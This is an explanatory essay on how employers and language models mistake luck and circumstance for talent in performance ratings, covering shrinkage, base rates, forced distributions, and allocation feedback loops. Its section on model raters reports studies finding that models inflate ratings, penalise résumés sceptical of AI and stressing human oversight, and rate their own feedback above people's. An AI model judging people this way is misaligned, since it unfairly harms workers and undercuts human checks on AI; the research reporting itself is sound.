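The best-known measurement of reliability for supervisors' ratings is a 1996 meta-analysis by Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt, who found an average of 0.52. Their figure measures how well two supervisors agree about the same person, which differs slightly from the quantity used in the formula. It could be too high if supervisors agree because they both watched a salesperson struggle in a poor territory, or too low if they disagree because they saw different parts of the job. About 0.5 is a sensible working assumption for the reliability of one supervisor's rating.

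More evidence moves the estimate closer to the score. If the worker averages 90 over three years and each year's luck is independent, reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the estimate from 75 to 82.5.

A worker whose score is adjusted from 90 to 75 may feel cheated, but the same formula raises a score of 30 to 45. The adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged if every score is equally reliable, but can change it if reliability differs. For example, a score of 90 with a reliability of 0.3 gives an estimate of 69, while a score of 80 with a reliability of 0.8 gives 76.

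### Flags for rare problems

Some systems produce a yes-or-no flag, such as "likely poor performer", instead of an estimate. Suppose 5% of a company's 1,000 staff are poor performers, and a tool catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 40 of the 50 poor performers and 95 of the 950 others, so only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are right.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, even though the tool is the same in each row of this table.

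| Poor performers among 1,000 staff | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as about 90% accurate in the company where 5% of employees are poor performers, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate there.

The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that someone is a poor performer from 5% to 30%. That is enough to justify a manager looking into the person's work, but not enough to justify dismissal. If the manager's own check is as accurate as the tool and makes independent mistakes, it will confirm 32 of the 40 poor performers and about 10 of the 95 others, so 77% of the people it confirms will be poor performers. But if the tool flagged people because they work on the complaints line and the manager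 looks at the same complaints, the second check will repeat most of the errors of the first.

Employers often don't know the base rate of poor performance. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal personnel policy, reports in *bad management* that only 0.3% of federal employees are rated below satisfactory. If that were the true share of poor performers, about 98% of the tool's flags would be wrong. But OPM gives the figure as evidence that supervisors rate too generously, so the true share is probably higher, and nobody knows by how much.

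### Why small samples fill both ends of a ranking

A ranking of workers fails when some workers' scores are much noisier than others', even though comparing workers with one another can seem to take the base rate into account.

Suppose a company ranks 200 call handlers by their average customer rating. Half have 400 ratings each, and the other half have only 25 each because they work on a line where few customers leave ratings. The two groups are equally good on average, and handlers' true averages within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1 stars. Single ratings vary by about one star, so chance typically moves a handler's average by 0.2 stars in the group with few ratings and by 0.05 stars in the group with many.

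Handlers with few ratings take about 17 of the top 20 places and about 17 of the bottom 20. The true averages of those 17 at the top are only about 0.07 stars above the company average, while those of the other three in the top 20, who have many ratings, are about 0.20 stars above it.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this can make the very best results less impressive than merely good ones. In the example, if a handler scores 0.25 stars above average, an employer who can't see how many ratings each handler has should expect the handler's true performance to be 0.085 above average. If the handler scores 0.35 above, the employer should expect slightly less, 0.080, because almost everyone with such an extreme score has few ratings.

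Repeated selection doesn't necessarily improve a workforce. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, analyse a model in which each period's performance is skill plus noise and the weakest performers drop out. The survivors' average skill can rise at first and then fall if luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally enormous, because the people who last longest are then mostly the extremely lucky ones. A salesperson with one huge inherited account could survive many annual cuts this way.

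Shrinkage would stop the company from mistaking noise for talent, but it would favor handlers with many ratings. Their scores have a reliability of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for handlers with few ratings. After shrinkage, handlers with many ratings take 17 of the top 20 places, although the two groups are equally good. Each estimate is the best available, but an excellent handler with 25 ratings has almost no chance of reaching the top. The company can solve this only by collecting more ratings for handlers who have few or by not using the ranking to award anything.

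### How certain a rank is

Employers can also state how uncertain a rank is. In *csranks*, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe software that calculates confidence sets for ranks, which are the ranges of ranks that fit each worker's data. Their example is the international PISA school tests, where small score differences decide a country's place, and the same method works for staff.

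If five handlers have 100 ratings each, chance alone can easily put two of their averages 0.2 or 0.3 stars apart. Because each handler is compared with four others, a gap has to exceed about 0.35 stars before we can be confident that one is really better. A handler's best possible rank is just below the colleagues who are clearly better, and the worst is just above those who are clearly worse.

| Handler | Average rating | Rank | Ranks that fit the data |
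|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 4.4 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 4.3 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 4.2 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| E | 3.9 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

These are marginal sets, each of which is right 95% of the time for one handler. For all five to be right at once, an employer needs simultaneous sets, which are wider because more comparisons can go wrong. Chetverikov and colleagues also cover sets for the "tau-best", which list everyone who could plausibly be among the top tau handlers. Here, A, B and C are all candidates for a bonus for the best handler, and D might deserve a warning for the worst as much as E.

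Teams are often small, and approximations that work for large samples may fail for them. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) offers a method for small samples. But all these sets account only for chance, so they can't show whether E came last because of a harder phone line.

### Forced distributions

Some employers go beyond ranking and fix in advance how many people may receive each rating, which managers call a forced distribution. A US rule for senior federal executives, published in the Federal Register, gives the example of reserving the top ratings for a fixed percentage of people.

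Federal regulations used to ban forced distributions of performance ratings. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, announced the end of the ban for senior executives in *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (Kupor, 2025). *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026) extended the change to most other staff from 6 August 2026. A whistleblower alleges that the immigration agency USCIS imposed a forced distribution months before the ban ended, according to *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026).

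OPM has limited the two highest ratings, Levels 4 and 5, to 40% of employees for fiscal year 2026. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) quotes OPM as calling the limit "a ceiling, not a target". According to the NASA memo in Cowing's *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards* (2026), agencies apply the limit separately to executives and to staff on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. The government sets no matching quota for low ratings.

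OPM has a reasonable case. About 60% of federal employees were rated in the top two categories, and in a 2024 survey only 47% agreed that their unit meaningfully recognises differences in performance. When ratings hardly vary, managers also rely more on stereotypes, as in the wage experiment by Pu and colleagues.

A cap on top ratings spreads ratings out without making them more reliable. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a reliability of 0.5. If an employer gives top ratings to the highest-rated 40%, about three in ten of them don't belong in the top 40% by lasting performance, and an equal number who do belong miss out. These errors matter less for a bonus, which can fairly reward one good year, than for a promotion.

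Group size matters too. A team of ten drawn at random from an agency has exactly four people who truly belong in the agency's top 40% only a quarter of the time. A limit of four top ratings in every team would therefore be wrong for most teams even if supervisors made no mistakes. OPM's *Questions and Answers on 5 CFR part 430, subpart B Final Regulations* avoids this by requiring compliance across the whole agency, and it lets an agency allow a strong unit more top ratings than a weak one. It also requires agencies to round down, so a 30% limit in an agency of 983 people would allow 294 top ratings, not 295.

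The limits also create a new attribution error, because a rating can now fall when the work has not changed. If the share of staff with top ratings drops from 60% to 40%, a third of the people who had them will lose them. The same OPM document tells employees who worry about this that there is "no way to determine that performance has not changed". That may be true of one person, but it is a poor explanation for a government-wide drop in one year.

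A manager or predictive model that later compares two years of ratings could mistake the new limit for a decline in the worker's performance. An IRS division has warned staff who get lower ratings this year against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" (Heckman, 2026, *IRS says it needs top performers*).

To decide who gets the scarce top ratings, managers compare employees in meetings that OPM calls calibration. OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) gives the example of two employees who both exceeded their goals. One supported routine operations and the other led an initiative that the department's secretary had prioritized, so the second had "greater organizational impact". A supervisor probably chose who would lead the initiative, which would make the assignment part of the employee's circumstances. Under the manual, managers should adjust for what is possible at an employee's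 grade, but the example does not adjust for who got the better assignment.

### Why people improve after a bad score

In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky described flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually flew worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the same thing would have happened even if the instructors had said nothing, because an exceptionally smooth landing usually involves some good luck and the next one is likely to be more ordinary.

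The shrinkage formula predicts how far scores will regress to the mean. If the average is 60, the reliability is 0.5 and luck is independent from year to year, a worker who scores 90 should expect about 75 next year, and one who scores 30 should expect about 45.

An employer may put the worker who scored 30 on a performance improvement plan, which *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes as setting very explicit targets and then assessing progress towards them. Suppose the target is a score of 40 next year and the plan has no effect. With the same standard deviation of 15, about 65% of the workers who scored 30 will reach the target anyway. The manager sees about two-thirds of them recover and credits the plan. The rest seem to have failed despite help, although many of them just had another unlucky year.

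The error can also discourage praise. If the worker with 90 gets an award and then scores 75, a manager may conclude that success made the worker complacent. An AI coaching tool that contacts the lowest scorers each month will seem to work for the same reason the plan does.

To measure the plan's effect, the employer needs a comparison group of people with equally low scores who aren't on the plan. Ideally it would choose at random who starts now and who starts three months later. If both groups improve by 15 points in those three months, the plan had no effect. If those who started at once improve by 20 points and the others by 15, the plan added about 5 points.

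### Which group's average

The strongest objection to shrinkage is that everyone belongs to many groups, and the estimate depends on which group's average the employer picks. Suppose a handler scores 90 in a team that averages 80, in a company that averages 60. Shrinking the score halfway to the company's average gives 75, and shrinking it halfway to the team's gives 85. If the team averaged 50, shrinking halfway to its average would give 70, so a strong worker would lose points for having weak colleagues.

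The right choice depends on why the team does well, which the scores alone don't show. If the company puts its best people in that team, the colleagues' high scores are evidence that this handler is good too, and 85 is right. If the team has easy customers who add 20 points to everyone's score, the company should subtract the 20 before shrinking the remaining 70 towards 60, which gives 65.

*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses when colleagues' results are useful as evidence of a worker's talent and when they are more useful as a benchmark. Colleagues who come from the same hiring pool and get the same training provide information about one another's talent. But the more their results share the same luck or conditions, the weaker that evidence becomes and the more useful colleagues are as a benchmark. An employer can learn which applies by watching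 what happens when people change teams, as economists did with teachers.

Scott (2009), in *Benchmarking Historical Corporate Performance*, defines a company's peer group as companies with similar expected scores. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which facts may count towards the expected score. OPM's manual lets agencies compare people across the whole agency or within a component, an occupation or a band of grades. It warns that an agency-wide comparison can be unfair to some occupations, while separate components may apply inconsistent standards. People in narrower groups are more alike, but the groups' averages are noisier. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, chance and the mix of people can easily move the average of a five-person team by 7 points.

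Shrinking scores toward demographic group averages raises a harder problem. Suppose men in a company average 65 and women 55, perhaps because supervisors underrate women. A man and a woman both score 90. Shrinking each score halfway to the group's average gives him 77.5 and her 72.5, so she ends up 5 points lower because she is a woman. If the gap comes from biased ratings, the calculation adds that bias to her score a second time. Even if the gap reflected real differences in performance, the calculation would lower her score more than his because of how other women performed.

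American law restricts the use of group averages to judge individuals. The Los Angeles water and power department made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but ruled that the department could not apply it to individual women, many of whom would not live longer than the average man. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when they select people for jobs or promotions. A court might not regard a performance score as such a test, but shrinking scores towards separate averages for men and women looks very much like what the department did.

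Team averages are legally safer, but they can have the same effect if, for example, most of the night shift are immigrants. Using one company-wide average for everyone who does the same job avoids this, because two people with the same record and the same amount of evidence then get the same estimate. This is somewhat less accurate when the groups really differ. Reporting raw scores would also avoid the choice of group, but it would attribute every lucky quarter to talent.

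The choice of average matters less as the evidence about each worker grows. At a reliability of 0.9, the estimates for the man and woman who both score 90 would differ by only 1 point, even if the employer unwisely used separate averages for men and women. For workers who produce only a few results a year, the group's average will still count for a lot.

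## How language models judge performance

An employer that shrinks scores with a formula chooses how far to shrink them and towards which average. A manager who asks a language model to rate a worker usually leaves the model to make both choices and to decide what caused the results. In experiments, models have allowed for chance better than people do when the prompt contained the right numbers, but have repeated several common human mistakes when it didn't.

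### Ratings without a standard

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, ran three studies with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. In the first, they asked the model to rate the 2024 performance of each S&P 500 company's chief executive from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), giving it only the executive's name and company. About 60% of the executives got a 3, and almost none got a 1. Managers' ratings of their own staff look much the same, with few people in the bottom two grades and most in the middle or just above it.

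A second version of the prompt defined the grades as fifths, with the best 20% of executives getting a 5 and the worst 20% a 1. The model still gave only 0.2% of executives a 1 and 3.4% a 2. Following the instruction would have produced an average rating of 3, but the actual average was 3.57, higher than the 3.41 under the vaguer scale.

Some of this clustering is defensible, because a rater who knows little about an executive should guess near the middle, which is also the estimate the shrinkage formula gives. But lack of information doesn't explain why the ratings were so lopsided, with under 4% of executives in grades that should have held 40%. Rilke and Sliwka suspect that the model rates generously because it was trained on writing about business leaders, which is seldom harsh. They didn't test this, and training a model to be agreeable could have the same effect.

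Rating the executives in groups of three or five spread the ratings out a little. It also raised the average further, and only 0.8% of executives were rated in the bottom fifth.

In the second study, the researchers had GPT-5-mini write short applications for three entry-level jobs at set quality levels, from the bottom fifth to the top fifth, and then had a separate session of the same model rate them. On the ordinary scale, the model mostly gave applications from the bottom fifth a 2 or a 3. When the grades were defined as fifths and each prompt contained five applications, it gave each grade to about 20% of the applications, the correct share. The average gap between an application's rating and its intended level was about half a grade for groups of five, compared with about three-quarters of a grade for single ratings.

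This was a fairly easy test, because the same model wrote and rated the texts. The study's example of a bad application is one long, rambling sentence in which the applicant admits to having used Excel "a bit". Weaknesses are seldom that obvious in real employees' files.

Rilke and Sliwka recommend that employers have models rate people in batches, but their studies used random groups, which real teams are not. If a model is given a team of five and in effect ranks its members, the weakest member of an excellent team will get a bottom grade. The order of the files could also affect the ratings. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, asked three older models to compare pairs of items in both orders, and the choice depended on the order in 30% to 66% of cases.

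### Rating a worker on one page in ten

The third study compared ratings with workers' actual scores. It reused an experiment that David Kusterer and Dirk Sliwka published in 2024, in which online workers each typed out text from ten pages of ten hard-to-read images. A rater saw the result of one randomly chosen page and estimated the percentage that the worker got right across all ten pages. The instructions gave the workers' average as 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.5. GPT-5-mini received the same instructions as the human raters.

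Its ratings followed a straight line almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × result on the page

This is the shrinkage formula in another form. With an average of 42.5 and a weight of 0.525, the formula gives 42.5 + 0.525 × (result − 42.5), which simplifies to about 20.2 + 0.525 × result. So the model moved every result a little less than halfway towards the average.

The weight is also about right. The variance of workers' overall results is 15.5², or 240. Luck on a single page of ten images adds a variance of roughly 200 for a typical worker, so the ideal weight would be about 240 ÷ (240 + 200), or 0.55, if all pages were equally hard. Some pages allowed 17 seconds and others up to 25, which makes a single page slightly less informative and lowers the ideal weight a little. Rilke and Sliwka estimated the ideal line from the workers' real results, and the model's ratings stayed very close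 to it.

On average, human ratings rose by 0.573 points for each additional point in the result shown, close to the model's 0.525. But raters who saw identical results gave very different ratings. The result shown explained 27% of the variation in human ratings, compared with 99% of the variation in the model's.

People who were told that the worker would earn $1 plus up to $2 more, depending on the rating, also rated the same page 9.7 points higher than other raters did. The difference was worth about 19 cents to the worker. Adding the same information to the model's prompt changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point. The table shows ratings calculated from the fitted lines.

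| Images right on the page | GPT-5-mini | Average human, no bonus | Average human, bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| 3 of 10 | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| 6 of 10 | 52 | 53 | 62 |
| 9 of 10 | 67 | 70 | 80 |

After adjusting for how misleading each page was, the model's ratings were closer than human ratings to workers' true results, by 8.9 points without a bonus and 12.6 points with one. Averaging several human raters would remove much of the scatter in their ratings, but the average would still be too generous.

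This is good evidence that a language model can avoid reading too much into a small sample, which is the mistake in the third premise of the argument that AI entrenches attribution errors. The evidence is limited because the prompt supplied the average and the spread. Without the average, the model would have had to shrink its estimate towards whatever it assumed about typing tests. The open model tested by Gao and colleagues overreacted to new values when it had to work out an average from 40 past ones. That was a different model and a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

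The study also had no lasting differences in circumstances, because each worker got every time limit equally often and luck decided which page the rater saw. Suppose instead that two typists would each get 50% right on an average page, but one always gets the 17-second pages and scores 40%. The formula rates them 46 and 41. With more pages, luck matters less, so a model correcting only for luck should give the results more weight. If that weight rises to 0.9, the gap between the two equally good typists grows from 5 points to 9. A model that corrects perfectly for luck therefore becomes more confident in this error as it sees more pages.

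### Whether models blame the person

Other researchers have asked models directly why someone succeeded or failed. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, wrote 140,000 prompts in which a named person succeeds or fails at something, in settings that include the workplace. The model chose between two internal explanations, effort and ability, and two external ones, the difficulty of the task and luck. The researchers then combined the probabilities of the four answers, using a measure from Malle's 2006 meta-analysis:

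*d* = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

If a model gives effort a probability of 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1, *d* is (0.5 + 0.2) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.4. A positive *d* means the model mainly credits or blames the person.

The three open models tested behaved differently. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, mostly chose difficulty and luck for both successes and failures. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B favoured effort and chose difficulty least. Two employers who bought different software could therefore get opposite explanations of the same missed target.

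Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups. White and Black men both received mostly external ones. The models often blamed French, German, Russian, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures. These patterns don't divide neatly into favoured and disfavoured groups, but they show that a name and a nationality can change the explanation of an otherwise identical result.

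Most prompts gave only a brief fact, such as that somebody had failed a programming class, so there was no correct answer to compare with the models' answers. One part of the study allows a rough check, because the researchers added a second person who attempted the same task and also failed. By Kelley's test of consensus, a shared failure is a reason to suspect that the task was hard, but all three models put more of the blame on the person being judged. One other failure is weak evidence that the task was hard, but it is no reason to blame the person more. A call handler's review may well mention that her colleagues also struggled in March, so employers have good reason to check whether newer models make this mistake.

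An older test shows how hard attribution error is to measure. The 2024 study of 30 biases by Malberg and colleagues described a controversial action by a manager and asked models for the best explanation. In one version the model was the manager, and in the other it was an observer. A model counted as biased if it explained its own action by the situation and someone else's by character. GPT-4o scored 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, well below its 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. But a model that always blamed character would score zero, because its two answers would match. Malle also found almost no such difference between actors and observers in people, so a low score is weak evidence that a model reads circumstances correctly.

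### Agreement with human judgments of blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models with human judges, using stories from classic attribution research and Reddit posts. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that people are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but picks that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model rates the responsibility and blame of each of the three as none, low, medium or high.

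The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same label as the human judges for 58% of the questions. Its ranking of the people in a story correlated with the judges' ranking at 0.63. Two psychologists who labelled the stories independently agreed 87% of the time, and the benchmark kept only the questions on which they agreed. Even the best models were therefore well short of human agreement on fairly clear cases. Among the open models, larger ones did better.

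Agreement with people is an imperfect target for performance reviews, since people make attribution errors. If a model properly accounted for circumstances and the human judges did not, its answer would be scored as wrong on the benchmark. The stories are also about moral blame for harm, and missing a sales target is rarely a moral matter.

Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five small models to detect whether a story involved each of five key factors in attribution theory. They then shifted the activations along each factor and checked whether the model's judgment changed in the expected direction. Strengthening the signals for intention and duty reliably increased the responsibility and blame that all five models assigned. Results were weakest for controllability, or whether the person could have prevented the outcome. This is the factor that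 matters most when a report is late because the data arrived late. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger ones that employers are likely to use.

### Base rates in tables and in prose

Current models solve explicit base-rate problems almost perfectly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The problems resembled that of the tool that flags poor performers, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. All six came so close to the right answers that Jhang could not use the task to look for base-rate neglect.

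The prompts in that experiment laid out the numbers clearly. In a small follow-up, Jhang put the numbers into a written story and tested two weaker models, with four problems per condition. GPT-4o mini missed the right answer by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 30. Asking GPT-4o mini to focus explicitly on updating from the base rate reduced its error to about 6 points, while asking for five estimates at once raised it to 19.

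Four problems are too few for precise figures, and stronger models may handle prose much better. But a personnel file is mostly prose, and the average rating for handlers on the complaints line, 2.9 stars, may be in a different document from the handler's review, or in no document at all. Skill at arithmetic helps a model little until someone finds that average.

Models can also give people low ratings for reasoning the same way the models do. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one of them a doctor and the other a nurse. Both models combined the prior odds with new evidence about as well as people do. But when a hypothetical person reasoned the same way and concluded that the man was more likely to be the doctor, the models rated that person's competence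 and morality even more harshly than human participants did.

The person in the puzzle only estimated a probability and did not treat anyone worse because of it. If an employer asks a model whether a manager's rating was fair, the model may object to a valid use of base rates because of how it sounds.

### Rewarding the wrong things

A rating can also go wrong because the model responds to something in the file that has little to do with the work, such as the person's attitude to AI. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, had a model rewrite the opening paragraph of 566 real résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one mentioned it neutrally, one did not mention it, and one was sceptical but professional, emphasising checks and human oversight. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

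The sceptical version lost all 21 match-ups, three for each model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet preferred the neutral version to it about 86% of the time. GPT-4o clearly preferred the trusting version to the neutral one, but Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral one by a similar margin. The models seem to penalise doubt about AI more consistently than they reward trust in it.

Some preference for AI skills is legitimate where the job needs them, but the models also favoured résumés that mentioned AI for jobs such as chef. The effect was modest compared with that of real differences in qualifications. In a performance review, a model might similarly underrate an analyst who writes that she checked every figure by hand because she did not trust the chatbot, though such caution can be valuable. In a follow-up simulation, GPT-4o played company boards with different attitudes to AI. The sceptical boards approved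 15% of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, and the trusting boards approved 87%. The researchers had written these attitudes into the prompts, so the result is better evidence of how models respond to instructions than of how real directors behave.

The preference also appears in models' stated opinions. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with opposing statements about work, and all ten favoured AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone. They also agreed that candidates with employment gaps are as capable as others. The models may still fail to allow for a 12-week absence when they judge a particular worker's output.

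Models may favour their own writing too. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared written feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. The model rated the assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and its own feedback higher. If the same happens in reviews, a worker who has a chatbot write her self-assessment could score above an equally good colleague who writes his own. The rater would then be crediting the worker for the tool's prose, which is the kind of attribution error the managers in Singapore worried about.

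The evidence on the halo effect is less clear. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 models score essays on several traits and measured how strongly the trait scores correlated after adjusting for the essays' overall quality. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 between models. Whether that is better or worse than people depends on how the adjustment is done. Analysing the human raters separately gave correlations between 0 and 0.26, while analysing the same raters together with the models gave correlations between 0.36 and 0.59. Employers have reason to be sceptical of a vendor that claims its system shows less halo than human managers unless the vendor explains how it made the comparison.

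### What carries over to real reviews

GPT-5-mini beat online workers who had only a single number to go on. A manager has usually watched an employee for months and can ask what happened, so the size of the model's advantage probably won't carry over to workplaces. Its consistency may carry over, and a model that gives the same rating with and without a bonus at stake would remove one common source of inflated reviews.

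The information in the prompt is a bigger difference. To repeat the conditions of the typing study, an employer would have to decide which workers are comparable and give the model their average, the spread, and the amount of evidence behind each result. Most annual reviews contain a few goals and some comments, which makes them more like the study of chief executives. An employer that gives a model such a review will probably get the familiar cluster of middling and good grades.

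The manager's comments can also bias the model's rating. Suppose a manager dislikes one handler and makes her calls sound 10 points worse than they were. A model that shrinks scores about halfway toward the average will still rate her about 5 points too low. If the manager writes similar comments every month for a year, the model may treat them as 12 independent pieces of evidence and give them more weight, although they all reflect one person's opinion. A generous manager's comments would raise the rating in the same way, so taking the manager out of the final step doesn't remove the manager's leniency.

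Notes also contain explanations. "Struggles under pressure" attributes the result to the handler, and the model may have no record that the phone system failed that week. In one part of their study, Raj and colleagues added an onlooker who gave a reason for the person's success or failure. The models' own explanations shifted, and they shifted again when the prompt also identified the onlooker's race, religion or nationality. The paper is inconsistent about which models were most affected, but if an onlooker's one-line explanation can influence a model's, a supervisor's account probably can too.

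An employer can reduce the manager's influence on the model's judgment by giving it dated events and figures without the manager's conclusions. A file that records "two reports late in March; data from finance arrived on the 28th" lets the model consider both the worker and the late data as causes. This works only if somebody recorded the date, and a manager who blames the worker has little reason to look it up.

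Telling a model in the prompt to avoid bias has uneven results. In tests by Huang and colleagues, warning models not to rely on a mental shortcut made them much less likely to pick whichever answer came first, but it lowered accuracy by about 4 points on judgment problems, which included base-rate neglect. More specific wording worked better in Nakayashiki's experiment. Jhang's results also support specific instructions about how to do the calculation, but more elaborate ones can easily make the answers worse.

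## How a mistaken score can reinforce itself

If an analyst gets a low rating because finance sent the data late, the mistake may persist even after later reports arrive on time, according to the fourth premise of the argument that AI entrenches attribution errors. Entrenchment means that a mistaken score changes a worker's later tasks, record or treatment in ways that make the mistake look correct.

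Software can copy a human bias, such as the generous grading that Rilke and Sliwka found in GPT-5-mini, or repeat one mistake about everyone on a complaints line. An employer can stop both by correcting the software, but a mistaken score can keep reinforcing itself after the correction. If a mistaken score sent a salesperson to a poor territory before the correction and her sales there are low, even a perfect count of them will support the original score.

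King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, "a prediction that brings about its own truth". A performance score can do this by affecting the work a person gets, the person's record and other people's expectations. This makes it hard to check a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true.

### Better work for higher scores

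ZoomInfo's *Do Better AEs Deserve Better Leads?* describes how the company, which sells software to sales teams, ranks its own account executives on five weighted measures of their performance over the last three months. Each lead, or potential customer, goes to the highest-ranked person who is free, and higher-ranked people get better leads. In a short version of the formula that an investor posted online, a salesperson who beats colleagues by 20% moves up a level, and one who trails them by 20% moves down a level.

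Chance alone would move many people under such a rule. If equally good salespeople close an average of 20 deals a quarter, about four in ten of them will finish a given quarter at least 20% above or below that average. ZoomInfo argues that its system gives customers the best person available, rewards hard work and keeps staff from depending on the luck of a good or bad territory. It has a point about territories, but a salesperson's circumstances now also include the quality of her leads, which depends on her last score.

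According to Privacy International's *Palermo court rules Glovo's driver scoring system is discriminatory*, riders for Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish food delivery company Glovo, got higher scores for completing more deliveries and for being available at peak times, and higher scores gave them more choice and better work. A rider who can choose busy hours will complete more deliveries, which raises the score again. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also found that the company ranked riders by score to decide who could book time slots first.

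The Palermo court ruled that the points system discriminated against disabled and older riders and those with special family circumstances. Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho for data protection violations in 2021 and again in November 2024, the second time for €5 million (Eurofound, *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, 2024). These rulings confirm that scores decided who got which hours, but nobody measured how far the scores of equally good riders diverged as a result.

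### Two equal workers

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to study software that sends police to areas where they have found crime before. The model applies equally well to sales, and it shows how far scores could drift.

Suppose two equally good salespeople, A and B, have made one sale each. The company gives more leads to whoever has sold more, so each worker's chance of making the next sale equals their share of past sales. At first, A and B each have a 1/2 chance. If A makes the next sale, A has two of the three sales and a 2/3 chance of making the one after that.

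| Next two sales | Probability | A's share of all four sales |
|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 75% |
| One each | 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 | 50% |
| Both to B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 25% |

All three outcomes are equally likely, and the same holds however long the process runs. After *n* new sales, any particular order in which A gets *k* of them has this probability:

*k*! × (*n* − *k*)! ÷ (*n* + 1)!

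There are *n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying this number by the probability of each order gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), which doesn't depend on *k*. So in the long run A's share of the sales is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. Half the time, one of the two equal workers ends up with at least three-quarters of the sales, and one time in five, one of them ends up with at least 90%.

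If the company had assigned leads at random, A would have had a 96% chance of getting between 40 and 60 of the next 100 sales, compared with 21% under the feedback rule. The split also stabilizes over time, so the same person stays ahead month after month, and an employer who checks whether the scores are consistent will find them consistent.

The early sales matter most. If A and B start with ten sales each instead of one, the chance that A's long-run share will be between 30% and 70% rises from 40% to 93%. An employer that still wants to reward past success can therefore limit the damage by giving everyone the same leads for longer at the start.

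The model behaves differently when the workers are not quite equal. Ensign and colleagues show that if police would find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another, the software eventually sends every patrol to the second. A company that allocated leads this way would eventually give them all to a salesperson who closes 11% of them and none to a colleague who closes 10%. However, this would take a very long time. By a rough calculation, the weaker salesperson would still have about a one-in-three chance of being ahead after 1,000 sales. Over a normal career, luck in the first few deals would matter more than the difference in ability.

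### Breaking the allocation loop

The simplest fix is to count success per lead. If salesperson A closes 18 of 90 leads and salesperson B closes 2 of 10, A has nine times as many sales, but both have closed 20% of their leads. Ensign and colleagues propose a version of this for police records. If officers visit an area on 90% of days, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they find there. In simulations, this brought the patrols back in line with the true crime rates.

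Success per lead has two weaknesses in sales. One is that B's rate comes from only ten leads, and a salesperson who closes one lead in five on average will close none of ten about 11% of the time. If the company then stops giving B leads, it will never learn that the rate was bad luck. The other is that leads differ in quality. Suppose both salespeople would close 30% of good leads and 20% of ordinary ones, but A gets the good ones because of a lucky quarter. A's rate will be 30% and B's will be 20%, and dividing by the number of leads does not correct the difference.

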